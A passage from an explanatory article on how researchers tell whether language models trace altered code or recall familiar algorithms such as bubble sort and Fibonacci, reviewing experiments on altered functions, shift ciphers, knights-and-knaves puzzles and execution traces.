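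The estimated share of errors due to recall can change a lot if the model recalls less often on altered functions than on common ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 91.7% on common functions and 37.3% on their altered versions. Under the simple mixture, these scores imply 54% recall and an 82% success rate at execution. But the model scored only 45.8% on random programs, where it had nothing familiar to recall. If 45.8% is its real success rate at execution, it recalled on about 85% of the common functions and 19% of the altered ones. The standard answer should then make up about 30% of its errors on the altered versions, compared with 87% under the simple mixture. These figures are only a guide, but they show that a large gap between the scores doesn't have to mean most wrong answers come from recall.

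If only a share d of the inputs is diagnostic, the gap shrinks to m × d, where m is the share of the time the model recalls. On primality with inputs from 1 to 100, a model that recalls 60% of the time would show a gap of only about 29 points.

**The test assumes that no slip happens to give the standard answer.** True-or-false outputs break this assumption, as the primality pair showed. Lists and large numbers are much safer, but a model might still misread the < in descending bubble sort as >, trace the rest perfectly, and return the standard answer after a genuine attempt at execution. Longer lists can help distinguish this misreading from recall. A model that traces has more chances to slip on a longer list, so it should return the exact standard answer less often, while a model that recalls should keep returning it.

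If the error rate rises during a run instead of staying constant, the estimate of e is wrong, but the gap between the two scores still equals m as long as both versions are affected equally. The same is true if the model uses correct shortcuts on some questions. These shortcuts raise the success rate on both versions, and we cannot tell from the two scores whether the model executed the code or found a quicker way.

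### Separating memory from noise in a cipher

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) fitted a statistical model of this kind to real answers on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW, and decoding moves each letter back.

Larger shifts take more counting, but they are not always rarer in training data. People on internet forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so it is by far the most common. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already shown that the models it tested could decode only the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, with any real success. Success on shifts of 1 and 3 could come from either memory or execution because, unlike a shift of 13, they are also easy.

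Prabhakar and colleagues tested three models on seven-letter strings, from likely words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with every shift from 1 to 25. They asked the models to decode one letter at a time and write down each step. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- Perfect rule-following gives 100% on every shift.
- Execution with slips does worst around 13. Moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward 1, so a shift of k needs only k or 26 − k steps, whichever is smaller.
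- Memorisation gives a spike at 13.
- A preference for likely outputs gives higher scores on real words than on nonsense.

GPT-4 showed all of these patterns except perfect rule-following. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, except for a jump at 13, where execution needs the most steps. When the shift went from 4 to 13, its score rose from 53% to 70% on likely words and from 8% to 26% on nonsense strings. If GPT-4 had only been executing the algorithm, it would have found the shift of 4 easier in both cases.

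GPT-4 was nearly perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and kept the task otherwise the same, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. GPT-4 also seems to have recalled some answers after getting the steps wrong. With likely words and a shift of 13, it gave the right word after a mistake in its written steps in 55 of 100 cases, compared with 34 of 100 for a shift of 4.

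Prabhakar and colleagues separated the factors using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while the others are held fixed. They included the probability of the coded input and of the decoded output, the frequency of the shift in web text, the size of the shift (k), and the smaller of k and 26 − k. Every factor except the input's probability had a clear effect, which supports a combination of memory, noisy execution and a preference for likely outputs.

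The regression shows that common shifts raise the odds of success but, unlike the mixture above, doesn't estimate how many answers GPT-4 recalled. The cipher also has no altered version in which to count standard answers. Memory shows up as unexpected successes at a shift of 13, rather than as the particular wrong answer it produces in altered code.

GPT-4's execution errors were not evenly scattered, which complicates the test with altered code. For letter shifts of 20 to 23, it often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction. The same mistake in a descending sort would produce an ascending list, which is the standard answer, even if the model recalled nothing. Padovan numbers are better in this respect, because no simple reversal turns the correct answer, 12, into the Fibonacci answer, 55.

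A preference for likely outputs could have the same effect. Lists in ascending order are common in text, so a model might output one regardless of the code. Researchers can check for this by giving the model an unfamiliar program that rearranges the same numbers and counting how often it answers with the ascending list. Only standard answers above that rate would be evidence that the model recognised bubble sort.

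The amount of recall may also depend on how hard the question is, though it is fixed in the mixture. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on common and rare versions of simple tasks. o1 sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but when all the words began with "i", which made sorting harder, it did substantially better on alphabetical order. We can't tell from the scores alone whether o1 was falling back on the familiar order or just making more slips in the unfamiliar one.

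### Measuring consistency

Another approach is to check whether a model that solves a problem can still solve it after a small change. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did this with knights and knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles, changes one statement or part of a statement, and finds the new solution. They define a memorisation score:

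score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus this ratio, so a model that solves 96 of 100 puzzles, and then 36 of those 96 after the change, scores 0.96 × (1 − 36/96) = 0.60. Without the accuracy factor, a model that solved two puzzles by luck and then failed both changed copies would look like a heavy memoriser. A low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

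The score equals m in the simple mixture when execution is perfect. Otherwise, slips raise it. If slips on the two copies are independent and execution succeeds with probability s, the expected score is

m + (1 − m) × s × (1 − s)

For m = 0.60 and s = 0.90 this gives 0.64, which is close to m. But a model that recalls nothing and executes correctly half the time would score 0.25, because the score counts its execution failures on changed puzzles as memorisation. Measuring what share of errors match the standard answer avoids this problem, as long as execution slips rarely produce that answer.

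Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles and found scores of around 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles in the training set. Changing a puzzle's logic exposed more memorisation than most changes to its wording. Accuracy was lowest, close to zero, when the puzzle redefined knights as liars. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept assuming that knights are truthful. If so, the models' answers should have every person's label reversed. Counting fully reversed answers would test this, just as counting standard answers tests for recall of an algorithm.

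The same training also improved the models on new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers shown, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A model can therefore rely heavily on recall and still have real skill. The model in the bubble sort example also recalls on 60% of questions, although it could execute 90% of them correctly.

For code models, *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses a related score that measures how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes slightly. The paper treats high sensitivity as a sign of memorisation, but here too it is unclear how much of the sensitivity comes from ordinary unreliability.

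Spiess and colleagues measure consistency across inputs by counting the programs for which a model gets every output right. GPT-5.2 answered 79.6% of the changed inputs correctly and got every output right on 56.1% of programs. If its errors had fallen at random across ten inputs per program, only about 10% of programs would have been free of them, so the errors were concentrated in certain programs. Random slips are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this pattern alone is not evidence of recall, since a model would also make many errors on programs that are hard to execute.

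### What studies of code count

Yang and colleagues count the answers that would be correct for the other version, which is the kind of count needed if a model mixes recall and execution. In their main results for the five pairs, La Malfa and colleagues report only accuracy. For simpler programs, they also report the average distance between the model's answer and the correct one. That measure would help a little with Fibonacci and Padovan numbers, because a recalled Fibonacci number differs from the correct Padovan number by 6,565 at n = 20, a larger error than most single slips in addition would cause. But an average cannot show whether many answers were wrong by exactly that amount.

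Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, give models new rules for familiar symbols, such as making + subtract. They mainly report accuracy and how much it drops between conditions. In this setup, the equivalent of the standard answer is the program's output under the usual rules. An ordinary interpreter could produce that output for most programs, so it would be easy to count how often models give it.

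Marinov and colleagues sort wrong answers by type, but for a different task. Their models read a program and the rules of its language, then predict whether the program will run or stop with an error, and which rule it breaks. On programs translated by a language model, 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 failures were "false successes", where it judged a faulty program valid. A model that assumes familiar-looking code works would make this mistake. But five out of every six programs in the test were faulty, so the model had far more chances to make this mistake than to reject a valid program.

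## What did the first experiments with altered algorithms find?

La Malfa and colleagues introduced this design in 2024 and published the results again in their 2025 extension. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were all accurate on the five standard algorithms and much less accurate on the altered versions. The results are a poor guide to current systems because these models have long been superseded, and the two from OpenAI were June 2023 versions that predate the first reasoning models. They still illustrate what recall can look like and how hard it is to prove.

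### The test of the five pairs

Each model simulated every algorithm and every altered version 50 times. The functions had neutral names, and the models had no code interpreter. The models were prompted to think step by step, so they could write out a trace.

Both papers show the scores only in plots, without exact figures. La Malfa and colleagues write that accuracy "dropped significantly" on the altered versions, but report no statistical test. With 50 simulations, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A large drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between models or between pairs could easily be noise.

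The 50 simulations may also provide less information than 50 independent tests would. La Malfa and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for the OpenAI models and 0.1 for Llama-3-70B. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question, so repeating an input adds little information. Producing 50 different lists for bubble sort is easy, but 50 different inputs for the Fibonacci routine would have to go up to about n = 50, where the Fibonacci numbers are in the billions. Neither paper lists the inputs, so the test may have repeated some of them.

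It is also unclear which descending sort the models received. One passage in the 2024 appendix describes bubble sort with > changed to <, but the code printed alongside the other pairs has the extra subtraction in each comparison. That subtraction could lower a model's score even if the model never recalled anything.

The most important missing detail is how many of the wrong answers matched the standard answer. La Malfa and colleagues mention only that a slight variation led to "errors of large order of magnitude". Recall would produce such errors. For n = 100, the standard sum is 4,950 and the alternating sum is −50, so a model that recalled the standard sum would be off by 5,000. However, a model that lost a digit partway through a long addition could also be off by thousands. The logs are in a public code repository, so someone could still count the standard answers.

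### Could these models have traced the code?

A model that can't execute even simple code will fail the altered version whether or not it recalls anything. Another experiment in the 2024 study gives some idea of how well these models could execute code they had never seen.

La Malfa and colleagues generated random programs of 10 to 50 lines. Each line added, subtracted or copied the values of a few variables, and the model had to give the final value of one of them. These programs don't resemble textbook routines, so recall should help little. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B did this reliably, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was next best.

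For n = 10, the Padovan routine makes 32 assignments inside its loop, fewer than the longest random programs contain, so GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B could probably have traced it. The comparison is imperfect because the random programs have no loops. Each of their steps has its own line, so a model doesn't have to count passes.

Three other models, AI21's Jurassic2-Ultra and Meta's older Llama-2-70B and CodeLlama-34B, failed even on short programs of this kind. La Malfa and colleagues did not test them on the five pairs, where low scores would have provided little evidence about recall.

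When models got the random programs wrong, they had usually given only the final result, without tracing the steps. La Malfa and colleagues saw this in more than 95% of cases with GPT-4.

### Short answers to long lists

Skipping the steps reduced accuracy much less in sorting, at least for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model stayed accurate on lists of 40 numbers even though it gave short answers, the "lazy execution" described earlier.

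GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably not silently making every comparison. Bubble sort makes 780 comparisons on 40 numbers, and a model that made an error in one of every thousand comparisons would have only a 46% chance of getting them all right (0.999⁷⁸⁰).

La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a long list makes up more of the prompt and so strengthens the model's existing tendency to produce ordered sequences. Another possible explanation is that the model avoided a long response, since writing out a list of 40 numbers after each of 39 passes would take 1,560 numbers.

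On less common sorting routines, the models wrote out the expected steps but failed even on short lists. They did better on familiar routines without writing out the steps, which suggests that their correct answers there did not depend on tracing.

The comparison between routines has a problem, though. La Malfa and colleagues tested each routine in an iterative version, which uses loops, and a recursive version, in which the function calls itself. In both papers, the code printed for recursive insertion sort is identical to the code for recursive selection sort, and the code for iterative selection sort is identical to the code for iterative bubble sort. If the experiments used this code, any difference in score within either pair is noise, because the model was given the same program under the same neutral name.

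The printed code also allows a better comparison, between insertion sort and Timsort, a more elaborate routine that sorts short stretches of a list and then merges them. The iterative version of Timsort in the appendix uses stretches of 32 numbers, so on lists of 10, 20 or 30 numbers it only performs an insertion sort. A model would have nearly the same work to do as on ordinary insertion sort, but the code would look less familiar.

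Lazy execution was also found in only one model. In the main text of their 2025 paper, La Malfa and colleagues describe the same trends in GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, but the detailed results in the appendix contradict this. In those results, GPT-4 keeps simulating on long lists. Llama-3-70B sorts poorly, and they conclude that it generally doesn't understand that the task is sorting. This is hard to reconcile with its good score on standard bubble sort in the test of the five pairs, unless that test used easier lists.

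La Malfa and colleagues report that a prompt asking for a full trace improved scores on the descending sort, so at least some of the answers without that prompt must have been wrong. This makes it less likely that the short answers all came from a correct shortcut rather than from recall. If the wrong answers were lists in ascending order, that would be stronger evidence of recall.

The 2025 paper has a related result for a slightly newer model. It compares sorting code with word problems in which the model has to find, say, the third-heaviest object in a group. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better on the sorting code when there were more numbers to sort, although a model that executes the code should do worse. Again, recall and a correct shortcut would both explain this, and the experiment had no altered version of the code to distinguish between them.

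### Missing numbers

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 often made a particular mistake when sorting long lists, which was to leave out repeated values. In the example that La Malfa and colleagues print, the input to bubble sort has 30 numbers, including 58 four times. The answer is in perfect ascending order but has only 29 numbers, with 58 appearing three times. (The text names GPT-4 as the model in one sentence and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the next.)

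Bubble sort only swaps neighbouring numbers, so it can't lose one. A model that got one comparison wrong would still have all 30 numbers, with one in the wrong place or, if a later pass corrected the mistake, all in the right order. An ordered list with one number missing looks more like the output of a model that wrote the numbers from smallest to largest and lost count of the 58s.

However, a model that traces the code could also lose a number. If it writes out the whole list after every pass, it has to copy 30 numbers each time and may skip one. The later passes would then sort the remaining 29 correctly. To rule this out, we would need to check the full response for a trace in which the 58 disappears partway through.

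La Malfa and colleagues suggest instead that the model skips a 58 because it generates text by estimating which continuation is likely, and four 58s in a row are very unlikely. The presence penalty, an option that discourages a model from repeating itself, was not the cause, because they had set it to zero.

The models must sometimes have kept repeated numbers. More than 99% of lists of 30 numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100 contain a repeat, as do practically all lists of 40, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo was accurate on lists of 40. The answer in the printed example also keeps both 6s and both 34s, so the difficulty may be longer runs of the same number.

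Recall on the descending sort can also go undetected when a model drops a repeated number, because an ascending list with one 58 missing no longer matches the standard answer exactly. Lists without repeated numbers would avoid most of this problem.

### Fibonacci as a likely continuation

La Malfa and colleagues also looked for signs of recall in the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They gave the beginning of a Fibonacci or Padovan function to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 made for completing text.

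The likely tokens for the Fibonacci function fitted what it was supposed to do, but the third most likely token for the Padovan function would have turned it into a Fibonacci function. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that models predict what a function does from a few dominant patterns in the code.

This shows that the model associates the two routines, but it's weak evidence that recall caused the wrong outputs. The model was completing a function without seeing its ending. Fibonacci functions are much more common than Padovan functions, so it was reasonable to give Fibonacci some probability. In output prediction, the whole function is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to guess the rest of the code. At a temperature of zero, the model would not have chosen the third most likely token anyway.

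A more direct test would be to run many of the model's completions of the Padovan function. The Fibonacci and Padovan routines return different numbers from n = 4 onwards, so it would be easy to count how often the model had written the wrong one. Meeus and colleagues later applied this approach to functions from training data, comparing changes to stored data as well as returned values.

La Malfa and colleagues also relate the errors to induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. In 2024 they wrote that their results partly contradict this mechanism, but in 2025 they wrote only that the results call it into question. Even the weaker claim is hard to support with accuracy scores, because a model could have working induction heads and still fall back on a familiar algorithm. The experiments didn't measure which parts of the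 network were active.

### A detector for memorised text

A standard way to check whether a model has seen a text in training is to look at the tokens it finds least likely. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from its training data contains fewer. The method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

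score = (1/|E|) Σ log p(token | the text before it)

The sum runs over E, the set of least likely tokens. A higher score means that even these tokens were fairly predictable, which suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

When La Malfa and colleagues applied this to the Fibonacci and Padovan functions, the least likely tokens overlapped, so the method could not distinguish the two functions. They suggest that rare tokens are less informative in code than in ordinary language because code is more structured. In a short function, the most surprising tokens may be arbitrary choices, such as which letter to use for a variable.

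The detector was designed to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, and both functions probably were, since they are common on GitHub. It may therefore be working correctly when it treats both as familiar, although La Malfa and colleagues call this a failure. The question here is whether the model gives the Fibonacci answer when given Padovan code, and the probability of the code itself does not show that.

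In the 2025 paper, a simpler check for memorised text did work. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct the beginnings of items from a public test about keeping track of objects, and it reproduced the rest almost word for word, including the answers. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored very well on both the original items and an equivalent task written as code, so a high score need not come from memorised wording.

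### The descending sort that does not sort

The lowest scores came from the broken descending sort in the 2024 appendix, on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both scored zero. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to a more convoluted way of swapping two numbers, but the code overwrites the smaller number instead of swapping it. With the variables renamed, the two lines in question are:

```python
numbers[k] = max(numbers[k], numbers[k+1])
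numbers[k+1] = min(numbers[k], numbers[k+1])
```

The second line never has any effect, because by the time it runs, the left-hand number is already at least as large as the right-hand one.

Each pass copies large numbers one place further to the left. By the end, every position holds the largest number that was originally at that position or anywhere to its right. On [2, 4, 1, 3], this gives [4, 4, 3, 3], and there are at least two natural ways to get this wrong:

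| Answer for [2, 4, 1, 3] | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| [4, 4, 3, 3] | Executing the code correctly |
| [4, 3, 2, 1] | Assuming that the two lines swap the numbers |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Recalling ordinary bubble sort |

A model that always answered with a sorted list, ascending or descending, would score zero or very close to it. The correct output is the input's numbers in descending order only if the input was already in that order, which almost never happens with a random list of ten.

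So the zero may well be due to recall, with the models producing the output of a standard sorting routine. It may also be due to faulty execution, because a model that traces every step could easily use the old value of `numbers[k]` in the second line instead of the new one. That mistake would turn the two lines into a proper swap and produce [4, 3, 2, 1]. La Malfa and colleagues don't report the models' answers, so we can't tell from the score alone which happened.

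The broken code could be turned into a useful test. Python works out everything to the right of an equals sign before it stores any of the results, so putting both operations on one line repairs the sort:

```python
numbers[k], numbers[k+1] = max(numbers[k], numbers[k+1]), min(numbers[k], numbers[k+1])
```

The repaired and broken versions look almost the same and perform the same operations, but they return different lists. A model that follows the code should give a different answer for each, while one that only recognises a descending sort would output [4, 3, 2, 1] for both.

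### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of the five pairs on newer models. The 2025 paper adds GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B to its other experiments, but its results for the pairs still come from the three original models.

*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) has a similar-sounding aim but tests whether models can write code rather than execute it. The prompt names an algorithm and a programming language, and the model has to write working code from memory, which the researchers then run on a fixed input. A correct program shows that the model knows the algorithm, but not whether it would notice a changed line in someone else's code.

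The closest evidence on later models comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested them on automatically altered functions. GPT-4o's score fell by about 20 points, while that of o3-mini, a reasoning model, barely fell. The functions kept their meaningful names, which should have made models more likely to rely on recall than in the original test, so o3-mini would probably have done well on the five pairs too.

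## Does writing out every step stop a model from recalling the answer?

Writing out the steps can help a model follow the code but doesn't guarantee that it will. o3-mini, whose score barely fell on altered functions, writes a long chain of steps before it answers. La Malfa and colleagues told their older models to think step by step too, but those models still did badly on the altered algorithms. Even a model that starts tracing the code correctly can switch to the standard algorithm partway through.

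### Why written steps can help

A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If it has to state a program's output immediately, it therefore does the same amount of computation before answering, whether the program takes five steps or five hundred. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) worked around this limit by having models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer.

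For code, the scratchpad was a trace that alternated between the line being executed and the values of the variables. If x is 1 and the next line adds 2 to it, the model writes that line and then x = 3. It can then work out the next state from what it has just written, without going back to the start of the program. The model also has to write a definite value at each step, which Nye and colleagues hoped would stop small errors inside the network from building up.

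Nye and colleagues tested a model with 137 billion parameters on 200 short, artificial programs. It got 20% right after training to answer directly, and 41.5% after training to write traces, which record each step of a program's execution. The traces also contain more information to learn from, which might have explained the gain. To check this, they took models trained to write out the steps of long additions and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had only been trained to answer directly, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the written steps available when the model answers.

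Traces did not help at first on programs written by people. With 374 training problems, the tracing model solved 5.1% of the test problems and the direct model solved 10.3%. Nye and colleagues then added about 17,000 programs that the model itself had written for the same training problems. This raised the tracing model's score to 17.3% but lowered the direct model's to 5.1%. Some of the added programs were wrong solutions, which are a little like altered versions because they attempt a known task but return something else. Nye and colleagues did not test the effect of these programs separately.

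*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, points out that a scratchpad stores the program's state, but nothing checks the step from one state to the next. If a model writes down a wrong value, it will continue from there. On an altered algorithm, the wrong value may be the one the standard algorithm would have produced.

### A prompt that asks for a full trace

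La Malfa and colleagues designed a prompt called Chain of Simulation to make models follow the code. It contains the program, followed by three instructions. The first two are "Simulate the above program instruction by instruction" and "Report the trace of the program at the end of each iteration." The third is to think step by step and give the function's output for a particular input.

The second instruction is ambiguous because an iteration of bubble sort could mean one comparison or one full pass through the list. With ten numbers, a model that reports once per pass writes out about ten lists but none of the 45 comparisons in between.

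The results depended on the model and the task:

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Code without loops | Better | Unchanged or slightly worse |
| Nested loops | Worse | Slightly better |
| Altered standard algorithms | Slightly better on most | Slightly better on most |

(One sentence in the 2024 paper lists nested loops among both the gains and the losses for GPT-4, but the caption to the results describes a loss.)

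La Malfa and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to GPT-4's tendency to solve nested loops by finding a pattern. The instruction to simulate presumably interfered with this more accurate shortcut.

Small gains in accuracy on altered algorithms are hard to interpret when the prompt makes a model write out every step. Suppose that without the prompt, a model recalls the standard answer, which is now wrong, on 60 of 100 questions and gets the other 40 right with a shortcut. If the prompt makes it trace all 100, and it traces correctly half the time, it will score 50. Accuracy has risen by only ten points, although the model no longer recalls any answers. The same gain could also mean that the model still recalls the standard answer on 50 questions. Only a count of the standard answers with and without the prompt would distinguish the two cases. La Malfa and colleagues claim in their 2024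 abstract that the prompt reduces memorisation, which may be true, but small gains in accuracy are weak evidence for it.

La Malfa and colleagues list the broken descending sort among the cases where the prompt did not help. Adding one to three example programs with traces didn't help either, and it made Llama-3-70B worse on long programs, partly because the examples used up space in the prompt. The example they print is also faulty. Its trace starts one variable at 4, but the program never gives that variable a value, so a real interpreter would stop with an error.

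### Does the answer come from the trace?

A model might recall the answer and write plausible steps to go with it. GPT-4 sometimes gave the right word on shift ciphers after making a mistake in its written steps, so the answer does not have to follow from the steps.

The early scratchpad results show the same thing in code. With the small training set, the tracing model of Nye and colleagues gave the right output for 24.6% of inputs but an exactly correct trace for only 6.7%, so nearly three quarters of its correct outputs came with a faulty trace. With much more training data, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, and the share of correct outputs with a faulty trace fell to about 9%. Some of the faults may have been harmless, such as a wrong value for a variable that the program never used again.

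*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, defines a simulation as coherent if it follows the ordinary logic of execution, even if the values in it are wrong. For example, if a model wrongly evaluates a condition as true and then takes the branch for true conditions, the simulation contains a mistake but is still coherent. If the model writes that the condition is false and takes that branch anyway, the simulation is incoherent, even if the final output is right. A correct output after incoherent steps is suspicious because the model may have reached it some other way.

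The researchers tested 16 models, including three reasoning models, on a standard set of Python problems called HumanEval. They found 81.42% of the simulations coherent. They also report figures of 46.92% for correct outputs and 53.08% for incorrect ones, but these are shares of the coherent simulations only. As shares of all simulations, the results are:

- 38% were coherent and gave the right output.
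- 43% were coherent and gave the wrong output.
- 19% were incoherent.

Most coherent simulations therefore ended in a wrong answer. Incoherence was most common in some of the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The main cause was natural-language shortcuts, which presumably include guessing what a function returns from its name or description.

Checking a trace only for coherence would not catch every case of recall. If a model writes "4 is greater than 2, so swap", the step is coherent, but it follows the standard bubble sort instead of the altered one. To catch this, someone has to compare the trace with the code.

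### Which errors appear in written reasoning

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of four models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The study used 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, some typical, some extreme and some invalid. The models got between 85% and 98% right, depending on the model, dataset and kind of input.

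For the valid inputs, the researchers read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and sorted the errors into nine types. Adding up their counts across models and datasets gives 1,400 errors:

| Type of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Using the wrong part of a list |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
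| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or faulty logic | 99 | Treating 2,639 as a prime number |
| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Misapplying Python's `split` |
| Hallucination | 34 | Inventing large numbers instead of calculating them |

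(Abdollahi and colleagues describe control-flow errors as the second most common type, but their own counts put these seventh.)

None of the nine error types is recall of a familiar program, but the models may still have recalled some answers. The programs were unaltered, so recall would usually have given the right answer, and the researchers examined only wrong answers. The study therefore also can't show how often a right answer followed a faulty trace.

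Some of the errors suggest how recall might look in altered code. Claude misread the loop `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting up from −11 to −1, as a loop between those numbers normally would. But the final −1 tells Python to count down, so the loop never runs. The misreported outputs also show that a model can trace a program correctly and then give a different answer. If a model's trace of a descending sort ended in [3, 2, 1] and it then answered [1, 2, 3], recall would be the first explanation to suspect.

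Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a tool could fix computation errors. For each of 439 wrong answers, they found the miscalculation and wrote and ran a short piece of Python to get the right value. They then gave the model that value and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. This corrected 258 answers. In the other 181, some models failed to use the value and others made new mistakes later.

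This overstates what a model could do with its own calculator, because the researchers had already located the mistake. They also report no comparison in which the models just tried again, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt. A calculator would not help a model that has recalled the wrong algorithm, because every calculation in its trace may be correct.

A trace recorded from a real run is more reliable than one written by a model. *Trace2ST* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reconstructs programs for industrial controllers from records of their inputs and outputs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced ten programs with altered versions but kept the original names. On held-out test data, the reconstructed programs agreed with the altered versions 98.1% of the time and with the originals only 40.9%. The system checks each program against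 the recorded trace, so it would usually reject a recalled original. In output prediction, however, giving the model such a record would reveal the answer.

### Finding the step where a trace goes wrong

A full trace can show when a model stops following the altered code. Descending bubble sort swaps two neighbours if the left one is smaller. Suppose a model traces it on [2, 4, 1, 3] and gets the first three comparisons right, which leaves [4, 2, 3, 1]. At the fourth comparison it wrongly swaps 4 and 2. The table shows the correct trace and two ways in which the model might continue:

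| Comparison | Correct trace | One slip | Ordinary bubble sort takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 4 and 2: no swap, [4, 2, 3, 1] | 4 and 2: swap, [2, 4, 3, 1] | 4 and 2: swap, [2, 4, 3, 1] |
| Fifth | 2 and 3: swap, [4, 3, 2, 1] | 4 and 3: no swap, [2, 4, 3, 1] | 4 and 3: swap, [2, 3, 4, 1] |
| Sixth | 4 and 3: no swap, [4, 3, 2, 1] | 2 and 4: swap, [4, 2, 3, 1] | 2 and 3: no swap, [2, 3, 4, 1] |

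The wrong swap alone is weak evidence that the model has reverted to ordinary bubble sort. A model can only swap or not swap, so any wrong decision about two different numbers matches what ordinary bubble sort would do. The later comparisons are more informative, because a model that slipped once goes back to applying the altered rule, while a model that has reverted gets every later decision wrong.

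In the last column, the model makes three wrong decisions in a row. If it slipped independently on 1% of comparisons, it would get all three wrong about once in a million attempts. Real slips are not independent, so the true probability would be higher, but a longer list would give many more decisions to check.

Neither faulty trace ends in the standard answer, [1, 2, 3, 4], so counting standard answers would miss a takeover that starts partway through and treat it as an ordinary execution mistake. The trace shows the difference if the model writes down every comparison. The difference is even clearer if the model also writes the condition, because a > would then appear where the program has a <.

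### Models trained on traces

Training on traces might make a model more likely to follow the code it is given. Meta trained its Code World Model, described in *CWM*, on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, among other data. As in the early scratchpads, the model writes the values of the variables at each step, then copies the line that runs next. On an altered algorithm, it would have to copy the changed line before working out its effect, which should make the change harder to overlook.

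Writing out every step only helps if the model copies the right instruction each time. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave the model programs that shuffle the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, usually because it wrote an instruction that was not in the program and continued from there. When Rahmani supplied the correct instruction at every step, leaving the model to work out only the variables' values, it was 90% accurate after 128 steps.

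The same weakness could affect an altered algorithm. If the model copied a > where the program has a <, it could then execute ordinary bubble sort perfectly. A researcher could easily test for this by counting how often the standard line replaces the altered one among the lines copied into the trace.

Neither Meta nor Rahmani reports such a test. Meta's evaluations of code execution cover outputs, full traces, whether programs finish, and how their running time grows. Rahmani used two standard sets of functions, chains of simple operations and the variable shuffles.

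Some of the model's training data could make recall either less or more likely. Meta's researchers recorded about three million attempts by a software agent to fix or complete code. In about 12% of them, the researchers had deliberately replaced an operator, and the agent had to repair the program. Training on these repairs could teach the model to notice a changed operator, but also to treat the change as a mistake and restore the original.

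The training data also includes 75 million plain-language descriptions of program runs, which another model wrote from real traces. These descriptions can skip repetitive parts of a loop or mention general properties of an algorithm. Meta's researchers kept a description if it reached the right final output, so they could have kept some with faulty explanations. The descriptions may teach the model useful shortcuts, but they may also teach it to rely on what it knows about an algorithm instead of reading every line.

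Evidence on the wider benefits of trace training is mixed. Rahmani cites one study in which traces of functions written by people made performance worse, possibly because the models learned what a trace looks like without learning to execute code. Newer datasets are more varied. For example, *CodeAlchemy* (2026) includes 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages, with several tests per program to make it run in different ways. Varying the inputs teaches a model that the same code can behave differently. To train against recall more directly, a dataset could pair standard algorithms with altered versions, so that almost identical code produces different traces.

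## What happens when the code stays the same and its symbols change meaning?

Researchers can also leave the program unchanged and redefine its symbols. For example, they can give a model ordinary bubble sort code and tell it that > now means "less than". The correct output for [3, 1, 2] is then [3, 2, 1], but a model that applies the usual meaning of > answers [1, 2, 3].

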